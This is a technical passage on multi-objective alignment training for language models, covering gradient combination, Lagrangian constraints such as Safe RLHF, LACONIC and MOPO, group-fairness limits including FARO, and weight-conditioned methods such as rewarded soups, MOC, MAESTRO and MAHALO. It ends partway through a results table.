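PAMA saves much more by not computing separate gradients. Per parameter and token, generating an answer takes about two operations, the forward pass another two and each backward pass four. The total is 8 with one combined gradient, 12 with two separate gradients and 16 with three. PAMA therefore saves about a third of the arithmetic with two objectives and half with three, not counting the reward models. A weighted sum saves just as much. He and Maghsudi report no run times. The saving in time could be smaller, because generation takes a larger share of the time than of the arithmetic. It could also be larger, since the gradient-based rule in the SAW experiments nearly tripled the time per GRPO step, and avoiding separate gradients there would have saved about 65%.

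Keeping the gradients separate adds less overhead for DPO when each objective has its own preference pairs. Even a weighted sum has to process every set of pairs, so the overhead is mainly extra memory.

### Memory and shortcuts

A full gradient for a 7-billion-parameter model takes 14 GB at 16 bits per number. Three gradients, one per objective, take 42 GB, on top of the model and the optimiser's own data. Li and colleagues avoid this by using only the gradients of the model's last layer, which take little compute because the calculation doesn't have to continue back through the rest of the network. The objective weights found this way guarantee a step that improves every objective only if the other layers stay fixed, since gradients that agree in the last layer may conflict elsewhere.

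Another option is to train small adapters and leave the original parameters unchanged. He and Maghsudi did this in their Llama 2 run, which fitted on one 48 GB GPU. If they attached the adapters to two matrices per layer, a common default, the model had about 34 million trainable parameters. Even at 32 bits per number, each gradient would take about 0.13 GB, so MGDA would have been feasible in that run too.

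### Comparison with a tuned weighted sum

RACO provides the best evidence for combining gradients, because Chen and colleagues compared it with a weighted DPO loss at five weight settings. On their summarising task, tuning the weighted loss over those settings would still have given worse results than RACO. RACO helped most when one objective had much more weight than the other. However, Chen and colleagues also tuned the correction radius $\rho$ between 0.4 and 0.8 for each model family, and every run had only two objectives.

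Li and colleagues found almost the reverse with P-GAPO, which beat a weighted sum of rewards when the weight on helpfulness was 0.4 or 0.6 but did slightly worse at 0.2 and 0.8. P-GAPO mainly corrects for scale, so normalising each reward separately might have brought similar gains without computing a gradient for each one.

The other comparisons don't test a tuned weighted sum. *MGDA-Decoupled* used only equal weights, and PAMA's main comparisons used one fixed sum. In Lu and Jiang's maths experiments, which are closer to training for accuracy and compute, MGDA lost far more accuracy than the weighted sum did on one model. Combining gradients did better in the robot-torque experiment, but that experiment used much simpler networks. None of the language-model experiments included an accuracy gap between groups of users.

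Before choosing a method, a developer can check whether the objectives' gradients conflict by computing them separately on a few batches and logging the angles between them. If the angles rarely exceed 90 degrees, there is little conflict to correct. If they often do, RACO is worth trying with DPO, where it adds little computation. With reinforcement learning, two runs with separate gradients for two objectives take about as much arithmetic as three weighted-sum runs, and current evidence favours using that compute to tune the weights in the sum.

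## Setting limits instead of weights

In constrained training, the developer chooses one objective to maximise and, before training, sets a limit on each of the others, such as an average of at most 2,000 tokens per answer or an accuracy gap of at most 2 points. With weighted sums and combined gradients, the developer learns only after training how much of each objective the model has given up.

### Multipliers

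The problem is to find

$$\max_{\pi}\; V(\pi) \qquad \text{with} \quad C_k(\pi) \le d_k \;\; \text{for } k = 1,\dots,K$$

Here $V$ is the average reward for the main objective, minus any KL penalty, $C_k$ is the average of a limited quantity, and $d_k$ is its limit. Training needs a single number to raise, so the usual method charges the policy for exceeding a limit. The result is the Lagrangian:

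$$\mathcal{L}(\pi,\lambda) = V(\pi) - \sum_{k=1}^{K} \lambda_k\,\big(C_k(\pi) - d_k\big), \qquad \lambda_k \ge 0$$

The charge $\lambda_k$ is called a multiplier. After each policy update, training adjusts it in proportion to the violation:

$$\lambda_k \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda_k + \eta\,(C_k - d_k)\big)$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. The multiplier rises while the policy exceeds the limit and falls, at most to zero, while the policy stays below it.

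While the multipliers stay fixed, the Lagrangian is an ordinary weighted sum. Constrained training adjusts the multipliers, so it is an automatic search for weights that meet the limits the developer sets. In the ideal case, it finds a policy that some fixed weights would also have produced.

Suppose the tenancy assistant can give long answers of 3,000 tokens, which are right 90% of the time, or short ones of 1,000 tokens, which are right 80% of the time. It is equally likely to give either at the start. The limit is an average of 2,000 tokens, and $\beta$ is 0.1. If we measure the excess as a fraction of the limit, a long answer's average reward is 0.1 higher than a short one's, and its penalty is $\lambda$ higher. The closed form then gives long answers a share of $\sigma\big((0.1-\lambda)/0.1\big)$. The table shows three updates to $\lambda$ with a step size of 0.3, assuming ideal training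 between them.

| Multiplier | Long answers | Average tokens | Excess | Next multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 2,462 | 23.1% | 0.069 |
| 0.069 | 58% | 2,152 | 7.6% | 0.092 |
| 0.092 | 52% | 2,039 | 2.0% | 0.098 |
| 0.098 | 50% | 2,010 | 0.5% | |

Further updates bring the multiplier to 0.1 and the average to 2,000 tokens. Accuracy falls from 87.3% to 85%.

The final multiplier also shows how much accuracy would improve under a looser limit. Raising the limit by 10%, or 200 tokens, would raise accuracy by about 0.1 × 10%, or 1 point. At the tenancy service's prices, that point is worth 0.5 cents per question and the extra tokens cost 0.2 cents, so this limit is too strict.

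Without the KL penalty, the ideal policy in this example gives only long answers when the multiplier is below 0.1 and only short ones when it is above. The average length then jumps between 3,000 and 1,000 tokens. The checkpoints may meet the limit on average, but no single one has the intended mix of long and short answers. Agnihotri (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization*, notes that Lagrangian methods often oscillate or enforce their limits only weakly. A smaller step size helps, as does choosing a final checkpoint that meets the limits on validation data.

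### Stating and checking a limit

A limit is easier to state than a weight because it describes the model's behaviour. In *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization*, Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2026) ask what a preference such as "0.6 helpful, 0.4 safe" would mean. That depends on the scale of the rewards, how training normalises them and how easily the model can earn them. In the GDPO experiments, for example, halving the length weight barely changed the number of over-long answers.

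A limit is also easier to audit. Someone who knows nothing about the training run can check whether the gap is at most 2 points by testing the finished model, whereas a weight of 0.3 on fairness doesn't correspond to any particular gap. But even if both groups score 85% in the test, the auditor needs about 1,700 questions from each group to bring a one-sided 95% confidence bound on the gap down to 2 points.

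For the same reason, developers should train to a stricter limit than the one they promise. A model that only just meets a limit in training has roughly a 50% chance of exceeding it on new questions, even ones of the same kind.

### Safe RLHF

Dai and colleagues brought this method to language models in *Safe RLHF* (2023). They collected separate judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness, trained a reward model on the first and a cost model on the second, and maximised helpfulness with a limit on average cost. *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) gives the cost model's loss, which for one pair of answers is

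$$-\log\sigma\big(c_h - c_s\big) \;-\; \log\sigma(s_h c_h) \;-\; \log\sigma(s_s c_s)$$

Here $c_h$ and $c_s$ are the costs of the more harmful and the safer answer, and each $s$ is 1 if annotators labeled that answer unsafe and −1 if they labeled it safe. The first term ranks the two answers, as in an ordinary reward model. The other terms push the costs of unsafe answers above zero and those of safe answers below it, so a cost limit of zero marks the boundary between safe and unsafe.

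The cost has that meaning only for a single answer, not for an average. For example, ninety answers with a cost of −1 and ten with a cost of 9 average zero. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) instead scores each answer 1 if it breaks a rule and 0 if it doesn't, so the limit is the share of answers that may break the rule.

Safe RLHF also divides the combined loss by $1+\lambda$. Helpfulness and harmlessness then have weights of $1/(1+\lambda)$ and $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$, which always sum to 1, so a rising multiplier changes the balance between them without enlarging the updates. Dai and colleagues add half of the KL penalty to each objective, so its total weight after the division is $\beta/2$ whatever the multiplier is. A larger multiplier therefore doesn't weaken the penalty for moving away from the starting model.

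Safe RLHF has had several successors. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) argues that Safe RLHF doesn't formally guarantee how likely the trained model is to meet its limit, and proposes limits that hold with a stated probability. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) applies the trade-off between reward and cost while the model generates answers, without changing the model itself.

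### A limit on tokens

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LACONIC*, use a multiplier to keep a reasoning model within a token budget. They first charged for length in proportion to $L/B - 1$, where $L$ is an answer's length and $B$ the budget. This made answers extremely short, because the charge rewards every token saved, even far below the budget. They therefore charge only for the excess:

$$\tilde r = r - \lambda\,\max\!\Big(\frac{L}{B} - 1,\; 0\Big)$$

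The multiplier still follows the average length, so long answers to hard questions can be offset by short ones to easy questions.

The multiplier also needs a ceiling. With a budget of 2,000 tokens and a multiplier of 1.5, a correct answer of 4,000 tokens scores −0.5, while a short wrong answer scores 0. A ceiling of $B/(L_{\max}-B)$, where $L_{\max}$ is the longest answer that training allows, prevents this. For the same budget and a maximum of 4,000 tokens, the ceiling is 1.

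On four maths benchmarks, the method cut the average answer of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, DeepScaleR, from 5,176 tokens to 2,462, while accuracy fell from 51.1% to 50.3%. Ordinary GRPO reached 48.4% with 3,484 tokens. The test average exceeded the budget of 2,000, mainly because answers to AIME problems averaged 3,976 tokens. A second model, trained to a budget of 1,500, averaged 2,914. The budget applied to the training questions, where answers were cut off at about 4,000 tokens, while the tests allowed 32,000. A service with a hard budget should therefore set its limit using the questions its users ask.

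LACONIC subtracts the length penalty before GRPO normalises the total, so the multiplier can cancel out just as a fixed weight does. Girgis and colleagues avoid this by normalising the reward and each penalty separately before applying the multipliers, as GDPO does with weights. They report that this kept to the limits more reliably in a grid game, simulated driving and a maths task. Separate normalisation penalises rare violations heavily, but a multiplier, unlike a fixed weight, can correct for this by falling once violations are rare enough.

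### Lower limits on secondary objectives

The method that Agnihotri and colleagues propose, MOPO, works directly on preference pairs, without a reward model. It maximises how often people would prefer the policy's answers on a primary objective, and requires a minimum rate on each secondary objective. The solution for given multipliers is

$$\pi(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{1}{\tau}\Big[p(y) + \sum_k \lambda_k\, q_k(y)\Big]\Big)$$

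where $p(y)$ and $q_k(y)$ are the probabilities that people prefer the answer $y$ to a comparison answer on the primary and the $k$-th secondary objective, and $\tau$ is the strength of the KL penalty. MOPO estimates the secondary rates from a fixed dataset, so it applies the limits to deliberately pessimistic estimates.

Agnihotri and colleagues argue that methods based on one combined reward cannot recover the full Pareto front. But their own solution also optimizes a weighted sum, with weights of 1 and $\lambda_k$, so any advantage must come from finding better weights or training more effectively.

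The experiments tested three objectives on Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model. MODPO is a version of DPO for weighted rewards, while RiC and PARM let a user supply the weights after training. The table shows normalised rewards.

| Method | Helpfulness | Humour | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF for helpfulness only | 0.76 | −0.42 | −0.23 |
| MODPO | 0.04 | −0.09 | 0.08 |
| RiC | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
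| PARM | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| MOPO | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.17 |

MOPO beat MODPO and RiC on every objective, but PARM scored higher than MOPO on harmlessness. In tests with two objectives and five runs per setting, MOPO usually ranked first or close to first. It also kept average answer length within a required range, the result most relevant to saving compute.

Agnihotri and colleagues say that developers rarely know suitable values for the limits, so in practice MOPO periodically resets each limit to a fraction of what an earlier version of the policy achieved. If that fraction is 0.9 and the policy falls to its limit each time, a rate of 70% could drop to 63% and then 57%. A developer who has promised a particular standard should keep the limit fixed.

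### When no policy meets every limit

Suppose the tenancy service also requires 85% accuracy, while limiting answers to an average of 1,200 tokens. The assistant can reach 85% only by giving long answers half of the time, which raises the average to 2,000 tokens, so it cannot meet both limits. Both multipliers then keep rising and push the policy in opposite directions, while any other objective, such as clarity, has less and less influence.

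*Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), like many other papers, sets a maximum for the multipliers. This keeps training stable, but once the multipliers reach the maximum, the run optimizes an ordinary weighted sum whose weights nobody chose as priorities. The developer should log the multipliers. If one keeps rising while the violation of its limit stays the same, the model probably can't meet that limit with that training method. Someone then has to relax a limit, and it is better to agree before training on which to relax first than to let the maximum values determine the order.

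### What a limit on the group gap does to single answers

Suppose groups A and B are the same size, and the model is more accurate for A. With accuracies $a$ and $b$ and a multiplier $\lambda$ on the gap, training maximises

$$\frac{a+b}{2} - \lambda\,(a-b) = (0.5-\lambda)\,a + (0.5+\lambda)\,b$$

The limit itself is a constant, so it drops out. What remains is a weight on correct answers for each group.

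| Multiplier | Weight on a correct answer for A | Weight on a correct answer for B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.6 | −0.1 | 1.1 |

Below 0.5, the limit shifts effort from group A to group B. Above 0.5, the model scores higher by giving group A wrong answers. Closing a gap by making the better-served group worse off is called levelling down.

In general, the threshold is the better-served group's share of users. In the earlier calculation, native speakers are 80% of users and get better answers, so the threshold is 0.8. If the other 20% got the better answers, it would be 0.2.

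A developer who sets a fixed weight can keep it below the threshold, but a multiplier rises as long as the gap exceeds its limit. Suppose the model is right 90% of the time for A and 80% for B, and no amount of training gets B above 84%. With a limit of 2 points, the multiplier passes 0.5 and training lowers A to 86%. B's users gain nothing from the drop in A's accuracy. Equality might justify it where the model helps people who compete, such as candidates in the same exam, but giving one tenant worse advice doesn't help another.

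Comparing models only on average accuracy and the gap between groups can hide a loss of accuracy. Suppose one model is 90% accurate for one group and 84% for the other, while a second model is 86% and 84% accurate for the same groups. The first model is at least as accurate for both groups, but it doesn't dominate the second because the second has a smaller gap. Listing each group's accuracy separately shows the loss.

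There are several ways to prevent levelling down:

- **Cap the multiplier** below the better-served group's share of users. With equal groups and a cap of 0.4, correct answers for A keep a weight of at least 0.1. The gap may then stay above its limit. A small weight also doesn't stop accuracy for A from falling if the model has limited capacity.
- **Set a minimum accuracy for each group** instead of a maximum gap. The multipliers then add to the weights, giving $0.5+\mu_A$ and $0.5+\mu_B$, so neither can become negative. A minimum of 84% for both groups would protect the accuracy that the tenancy assistant had before training.
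- **Combine the gap limit with a minimum for the better-served group.** If the model can't meet both, the multipliers keep rising and the developer learns that the gap limit is out of reach.

### Training for the worst-off group

Max-min training removes the need to choose a gap or a minimum. It maximises the result of whichever group does worst:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{g}\; V_g(\pi)$$

where $V_g$ is the average result for group $g$. This is the same as maximising a common minimum that every group must reach. The multipliers on those requirements are group weights that sum to 1, and a common update is

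$$w_g \leftarrow \frac{w_g\,e^{-\eta V_g}}{\sum_h w_h\,e^{-\eta V_h}}$$

If two groups have accuracies of 90% and 80% and start with equal weights, one update with $\eta = 5$ gives them weights of 0.38 and 0.62. Group-robust training similarly gives more weight to the group with the highest loss.

Max-min protects groups however small they are and never rewards errors, since lowering the best group's accuracy cannot raise the minimum. It is also a reasonable choice when users' preferences differ and a majority would otherwise decide every answer.

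The main objection to maximizing the worst-served group's accuracy is that it accepts any loss to the better-served group for the smallest gain to the worst-served. It ranks a model with accuracies of 81% and 80.5% for the two groups above one with 90% and 80%. If the first group makes up 80% of users, choosing the higher-ranked model lowers overall accuracy from 88% to 80.9%.

With small samples, chance also affects which group gains weight. If 20 groups all have a true accuracy of 85% and a batch contains 50 questions from each, the lowest measured accuracy will typically be about 76%, and training will move weight to that group even though it is no worse than the others. A group whose questions are harder, or whose reference answers contain errors, can hold most of the weight permanently. Measuring each group's shortfall from its own best attainable accuracy, as Chebyshev scalarisation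 does for objectives, corrects for difficulty but requires estimating that accuracy.

A less extreme option is the Gini welfare function, which Siddique, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning*, use for agents other than language models. It sorts the groups from worst to best and gives the worst the largest weight. Equal weights would give the plain average, and putting all the weight on the worst group would give max-min. For two groups of equal size, weights of $0.5+\lambda$ on the worse and $0.5-\lambda$ on the better give

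$$(0.5+\lambda)\min(a,b) + (0.5-\lambda)\max(a,b) = \frac{a+b}{2} - \lambda\,\lvert a-b\rvert$$

This is the gap penalty again. Siddique and colleagues require all weights to be positive, which keeps $\lambda$ below 0.5 and rules out levelling down. At $\lambda = 0.2$, the model with accuracies of 90% and 80% scores 83 and the one with 81% and 80.5% scores 80.65, so the more accurate model ranks higher.

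### FARO: limits on the reward model

Choi and colleagues, most of them at MIT, apply the limits one step earlier, to the reward model. Their method, FARO (February 2026), fits the reward model to human preferences while limiting how much its agreement with those preferences may differ between groups:

$$\min_{\phi}\;\max_{\lambda\ge 0}\;\; \mathcal{L}_R(\phi) + \sum_{k}\lambda_k\, c_k(\phi)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_R$ is the usual reward-model loss and each $c_k$ is the amount by which a difference between groups exceeds its limit. A developer can choose limits based on demographic parity, equalised odds or counterfactual fairness, in the adapted forms described earlier.

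FARO compares every group with one reference group to save computation. Three genders and three kinds of employment make nine groups, so parity takes 16 constraints instead of the 72 needed to compare all pairs. This makes the limits looser, because two groups that are each within 2 points of the reference can be 4 points apart.

The algorithm works as follows:

1. Set all multipliers to zero.
2. Train a reward model on the combined loss until it almost stops improving.
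3. Measure the differences between groups. Raise the multipliers on limits that the reward model exceeds and lower the others, keeping each between zero and a maximum $R$.
4. Repeat the second and third steps $T$ times, then average the parameters of the $T$ reward models.

Choi and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the remaining violation is at most

$$\rho \;+\; \kappa_1\, R\, T^{-1/2} \;+\; \kappa_2\,\big(\ln(1/\delta)\,/\,n_{\min}\big)^{1/2}$$

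The stated bound gives no values for the factors $\kappa_1$ and $\kappa_2$. The first term, $\rho$, is the error from stopping each round of training early, and the second falls with more rounds. The third depends on $n_{\min}$, the amount of data from the smallest group. Neither more compute nor more data from the other groups reduces it. If $\kappa_2$ were 1, this term would be 17 points at 95% confidence with 100 comparisons from the smallest group, and 1.7 points with 10,000. Dividing people into more specific groups weakens the guarantee because it leaves less data from the smallest group.

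The proof also assumes that the constraints are convex in the parameters, which is not true of neural networks in general. Averaging is a particular concern because the published algorithm restarts each round from random parameters, and the average of two separately trained networks can perform much worse than either.

### FARO's results

Choi and colleagues first tested the method on predicting employment from US census data. They compared it with an unconstrained classifier and one adjusted for fairness after training. Lower is better for every row except accuracy.

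| Measure | Unconstrained | Adjusted afterwards | FARO, parity | FARO, equalised odds | FARO, counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.877 ± 0.019 | 0.879 ± 0.014 | 0.889 ± 0.013 | 0.884 ± 0.019 | 0.884 ± 0.016 |
| Calibration error | 0.115 ± 0.007 | 0.109 ± 0.006 | 0.105 ± 0.004 | 0.114 ± 0.005 | 0.105 ± 0.009 |
| Parity gap | 0.037 ± 0.026 | 0.026 ± 0.021 | 0.007 ± 0.005 | 0.012 ± 0.010 | 0.018 ± 0.010 |
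| Equalised-odds gap | 0.112 ± 0.132 | 0.109 ± 0.105 | 0.111 ± 0.071 | 0.073 ± 0.037 | 0.105 ± 0.066 |
| Counterfactual gap | 0.062 ± 0.021 | 0.063 ± 0.027 | 0.047 ± 0.021 | 0.067 ± 0.026 | 0.042 ± 0.008 |

The parity limit cut the parity gap from 3.7 points to 0.7 with no loss of overall accuracy. This is the clearest result, although the two ranges touch. The equalised-odds result is much weaker because the original gap of 11.2 points has an error of 13.2. Limiting one kind of gap also didn't reliably reduce the others. For example, the parity limit left the equalised-odds gap at 11.1 points. The table doesn't give accuracy for each group, so some levelling down is possible.

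For language models, Choi and colleagues trained reward models on PRISM, a set of human preferences that records who expressed them, and tested the reward models on BBQ, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions about social groups. The text of BBQ's ambiguous questions doesn't contain the answer, so the model should choose "unknown" instead of relying on a stereotype. Each cell gives the bias score on these questions, where zero means no bias, followed by accuracy.

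| Model | Original | Parity | Equalised odds | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 14.7 / 63.9% | 6.8 / 63.2% | 13.0 / 63.7% | 10.6 / 62.9% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 11.9 / 42.1% | 9.2 / 46.6% | 10.9 / 44.0% | 9.0 / 45.9% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 11.4 / 59.0% | 9.1 / 59.2% | 10.9 / 57.7% | 8.0 / 58.9% |

Bias fell in all nine cases, and accuracy changed little except on Phi-3-Mini, where it rose. In a separate test, the reward model picked the best of ten answers to prompts that mention demographic groups. On Gemma, this cut toxicity to 19–46% of its level without selection, depending on the kind of limit. On the other two models, toxicity stayed at 91–100% of that level.

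These results have no error bars, and they are compared only with the original models, not with a reward model trained on PRISM without limits. They therefore don't show how much of the improvement came from the limits and how much from the preference data.

### Does an even-handed reward model give fair answers?

Choi and colleagues claim to prove that a policy trained on a FARO reward model is at least as fair as one trained on an ordinary reward model, up to a small error. In the proof, they assert that a smaller fairness gap in the reward model always leads to a smaller one in the policy, but a simple example shows that this can be false.

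Suppose each question has a good, a mediocre and a poor answer, and everyone prefers them in that order. A reward model scores them as follows.

| Answer | Score for native speakers | Score for non-native speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 2 | 1 |
| Mediocre | 0 | 2 |
| Poor | 1 | 0 |

For each group, the reward model ranks two of the three pairs correctly, and its average probability for the preferred answer is 0.63. It therefore exactly satisfies FARO's versions of both parity and equalised odds. But a policy that starts with equal probabilities and trains on these scores at $\beta = 0.1$ will almost always give native speakers the good answer and non-native speakers the mediocre one.

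A reward model that agreed with one group more than the other could produce a fairer policy. Suppose it ranked a good, a mediocre and a poor answer correctly for native speakers, but swapped the mediocre and poor answers for non-native speakers. Agreement would be lower for non-native speakers, because it counts every pair in the data. Both groups would still get the good answer, because training depends mostly on which answer scores highest.

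The BBQ and toxicity tests don't settle the question, because in both the reward model selected answers and no policy was trained on its scores. FARO is still useful for reducing a known source of bias before training starts. A developer who has promised a maximum gap should measure it on the trained policy's own answers, and apply the limit there if the gap is too large.

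## Training one model that serves many trade-offs

The methods described so far fix one balance between the objectives before anyone uses the model, but users want different balances. A tenant reading on a phone may want a short answer, while a caseworker preparing for a hearing may accept a long one for slightly better accuracy. A developer can serve both with one model that takes a weight vector along with the question, so the balance can be set after training.

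### The cost of one run per weight vector

The direct way to offer a choice is to train a separate model for every weight vector on a grid. If each weight is a multiple of $1/k$ and there are $n$ objectives, the number of runs is

$$\binom{k+n-1}{n-1}$$

With steps of 0.1 ($k = 10$), this gives the 11 and 66 runs counted earlier for two and three objectives, and 286 for four. In *Which Preferences to Train On?*, Lee, Cho and Park (2026) used a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model with rewards for harmlessness and helpfulness, and their 11 runs took 102 GPU-hours, or about 9.3 each. At that rate, 66 runs would take about 610 GPU-hours and 286 about 2,650. The model's answers were short, so the same grid would take far more GPU-hours for a reasoning model.

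### Averaging separately trained models

Rewarded soups, the 2023 method of Ramé and colleagues, needs only one run per objective:

1. Start from one fine-tuned model and make a copy for each objective.
2. Train each copy with reinforcement learning on its own reward.
3. When a user supplies weights, average the copies' parameters in those proportions:

$$\theta(w) = \sum_{m=1}^{n} w_m\,\theta^{(m)}$$

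Here $\theta^{(m)}$ stands for the parameters of the copy trained on objective $m$.

Averaging the weights of two arbitrary networks can lose the abilities of both. Suppose two tiny networks each return their input unchanged. In the first, hidden unit 1 handles positive inputs and unit 2 handles negative ones, and in the second the roles are swapped. Averaging gives both units an input weight of zero, so the merged network returns 0 for every input. The networks therefore need to be fine-tuned from the same starting model. This usually avoids the problem because their units begin with the same roles and fine-tuning changes them only slightly. Even then, the method relies on behaviour changing smoothly as the weights move from one network's values to the other's, and training never optimises the mixtures in between.

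Bone Soups, a variant from 2025, trains each copy on an unequal mixture of the rewards, such as 70% of one and 30% of the other, and adjusts the averaging to match. Lee and colleagues found that it worked better than plain averaging. However, the front collapsed at some mixtures, especially at 60%, the value the original paper had suggested.

Averaging also makes the service harder to run. Users with different weights need different parameters, so a server can't easily process their questions together.

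### Giving the model the weights as input

A single model can instead learn to respond to the weight vector. Training draws a vector for each prompt, shows it to the model, and uses the same vector to combine the rewards:

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{w\sim p}\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, V_i\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid \cdot, w)\big)\Big]$$

where $p$ is the distribution from which training draws the weights and $V_i$ is the average reward on objective $i$.

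Two methods from 2024 came close to this design. Rewards-in-Context (RiC) scores a set of answers, writes the scores into the prompts and fine-tunes the model to produce the matching answers. After training, a formula converts a user's weights into target scores. This avoids reinforcement learning, but the developer has to know the range of each reward, and the model mostly learns to reproduce answers of a requested quality. Panacea trains small low-rank adapters, whose changes to the model are sums of separate components, and uses the user's weights to set the strength of some of those components.

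*COS-DPO* (Ren, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to DPO. Each training step draws a weight vector, feeds it to the model and minimises the DPO losses weighted by that vector. For language models, the vector acts through a mask on a learned prefix, so the architecture stays the same. The work came partly from Amazon, where product search has to balance relevance, diversity and fairness, and priorities vary between product categories.

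COS-DPO also provides a second control, over how far the model moves from its starting point. If $s_0$ and $s$ are the starting and trained models' scores for an answer (for a language model, its log-probabilities), then

$$s_{c\beta} = \Big(1-\frac{1}{c}\Big)\,s_0 + \frac{1}{c}\,s$$

gives the scores that training with a KL penalty $c$ times as strong would have produced. If the starting model gives two answers equally often and the trained model gives the better one 90% of the time, doubling the penalty after training lowers that share to 75%. The formula is exact for the probabilities of whole answers. Applying it to each token as the model writes is only an approximation.

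*One Model for All* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a reinforcement learning version called MOC. It places the weights before the prompt and trains the model both to maximize the usual weighted sum of rewards and to bring the average rewards close to the weights themselves, so that weights of 0.8 and 0.2 become target rewards of 0.8 and 0.2. MOC balances these two goals with the shortest-combination rule from MGDA, which it applies to advantages to avoid computing extra gradients.

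A toy task shows what the second goal adds. An agent can fish or gather wood, and each fish or log earns one point. Models trained on a weighted sum mostly settled on one activity, as expected when the best achievable combinations of fish and wood lie close to a straight line. MOC's single model divided its effort roughly according to the weights it was given.

The second goal, matching the rewards to the weights, can also stop the model from improving. Suppose both weights are 0.5 and both average rewards have reached 1. The weighted sum pushes both rewards up, while the matching term pushes them down with equal force. MOC's balancing rule then gives the two goals equal weight, so the update is zero unless the permitted mismatch is wide enough to switch off the matching term. The result therefore depends heavily on how the developer scales the rewards.

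In the main experiments, He and colleagues trained Llama models on 11 weight vectors, using one 48 GB GPU for the 7-billion-parameter model. On humour and helpfulness, MOC's hypervolume was 14.2, compared with 6.1 to 6.8 for RiC, rewarded soups and separately trained models. On harmlessness and helpfulness, it was 10.2, compared with 8.9 to 9.3. The separately trained models covered only five weight vectors, which puts them at a disadvantage on hypervolume.

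### Choosing which weights to train on

All these methods fix in advance how often training uses each weight vector. They often draw the weights from a Dirichlet distribution, which has one parameter $\alpha_i$ per objective. With two objectives, parameters of (0.5, 0.5) mostly give lopsided weights, (1, 1) makes every balance equally likely, and (5, 5) mostly gives weights near one half. When Lee and colleagues compared these three settings, (5, 5) was the best for harmlessness and helpfulness but the worst for humour and helpfulness, so a developer can't rely on one setting for every pair of objectives.

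Their method, MAESTRO, adjusts the distribution during training. It states the weights in plain language, for example "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", followed by a description of each objective. Each iteration then has four steps:

1. Draw eight weight vectors, put each in front of a prompt and sample an answer.
2. For each objective, score every answer by roughly how it ranks among the eight, then combine its ranks using its own weights.
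3. Shift the distribution towards weight vectors whose answers scored badly.
4. Draw weight vectors for 64 prompts from the new distribution, and update the policy with PPO on the ordinary weighted sum.

The third step multiplies each parameter by an exponential:

$$\alpha_i \leftarrow \alpha_i\, e^{-\eta g_i}, \qquad g_i = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{j=1}^{B} (R_j - b)\Big(\log w_{j,i} - \psi(\alpha_i) + \psi\big(\textstyle\sum_l \alpha_l\big)\Big)$$

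Here $B$ is the number of answers, $R_j$ is the combined score of answer $j$, $b$ is the average score, $w_{j,i}$ is the weight answer $j$ had on objective $i$, and $\psi$ is the digamma function. Suppose both parameters are 1 and there are only two answers. The answer with weights (0.8, 0.2) scores 0.3, and the one with weights (0.2, 0.8) scores 0.7. Then $g_1$ is −0.14 and $g_2$ is +0.14. With $\eta = 0.1$, the parameters become 1.014 and 0.986, and the average weight on the first objective rises from 0.500 to 0.507. The shift is small, but it accumulates if the same weights keep producing low scores.

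The table gives hypervolumes averaged over five random seeds. The GPU-hours are for the first pair of objectives.

| Method | Models to keep | GPU-hours | Harmless and helpful | Humorous and helpful | Good and faithful summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded soups | 2 | 18.5 | 8.79 | 5.54 | 0.92 |
| Bone Soups | 2 | at least 18.8 | 9.48 | 6.98 | 1.47 |
| RiC | 1 | 20.1 | 6.60 | 4.55 | 1.32 |
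| Panacea | 1 | 20.4 | 7.72 | 4.46 | 0.79 |
| MAESTRO | 1 | 9.0 | 10.59 | 8.87 | 1.48 |

MAESTRO was clearly ahead on the first two pairs and level with Bone Soups on summaries. Training it took about as long as one ordinary run, while the soups need two runs. It also matched or beat the 11 separately trained models on the assistant tasks. With ideal training, a dedicated model would do at least as well as a shared one on the trade-off it was trained for, so the dedicated models were probably undertrained after a single pass over the data. The baselines did not include MOC.

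One weakness of the adaptive distribution is that it favours weights with low scores, even where the model can't improve. If two rewards rank the answers in opposite orders, every answer has a combined rank score of about 0.5 at equal weights, while the best answer at weights of 0.8 and 0.2 can reach 0.8. Training then drifts towards equal weights, even though the model can't improve its score there. MAESTRO still matched or beat all three fixed distributions on both pairs.

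### Separate output heads

A language model's last layer, its output head, turns an internal summary of the text so far into a score for every possible next token. MAHALO, which Shen and colleagues presented at ICML 2026, gives each objective its own head and shares the rest of the network:

1. Copy the original output head once per objective, with small random changes.
2. Collect preference pairs for each objective separately.
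3. Train each head with DPO on its own pairs, while all the pairs together update the shared network.
4. When answering, average the heads' token scores with the user's weights.

Suppose the choice is between two tokens. The accuracy head gives the first a probability of 90%, and the engagement head gives it 40%. Averaging the two heads' scores with equal weights gives the first token a probability of 71%.

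Separate heads help most when the preference data conflict. Shen and colleagues built a set of 7,500 pairs in which helpfulness and honesty favoured different answers. An ordinary single-head model trained on them fell from 58.0% to 34.0% on helpfulness and from 30.4% to 7.3% on honesty. With two heads, the helpfulness head scored 62.0% on helpfulness and 35.0% on honesty, and the honesty head scored 60.5% and 36.0%. The second head adds only about 1 GB of memory and 13% to the response time of a 7-billion-parameter model.

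The heads give much weaker control. The table shows results for a Qwen2.5 model of that size on competition maths, where another language model judged whether the explanations were engaging.

| Weights on accuracy and engagement | Accuracy | Engaging answers |
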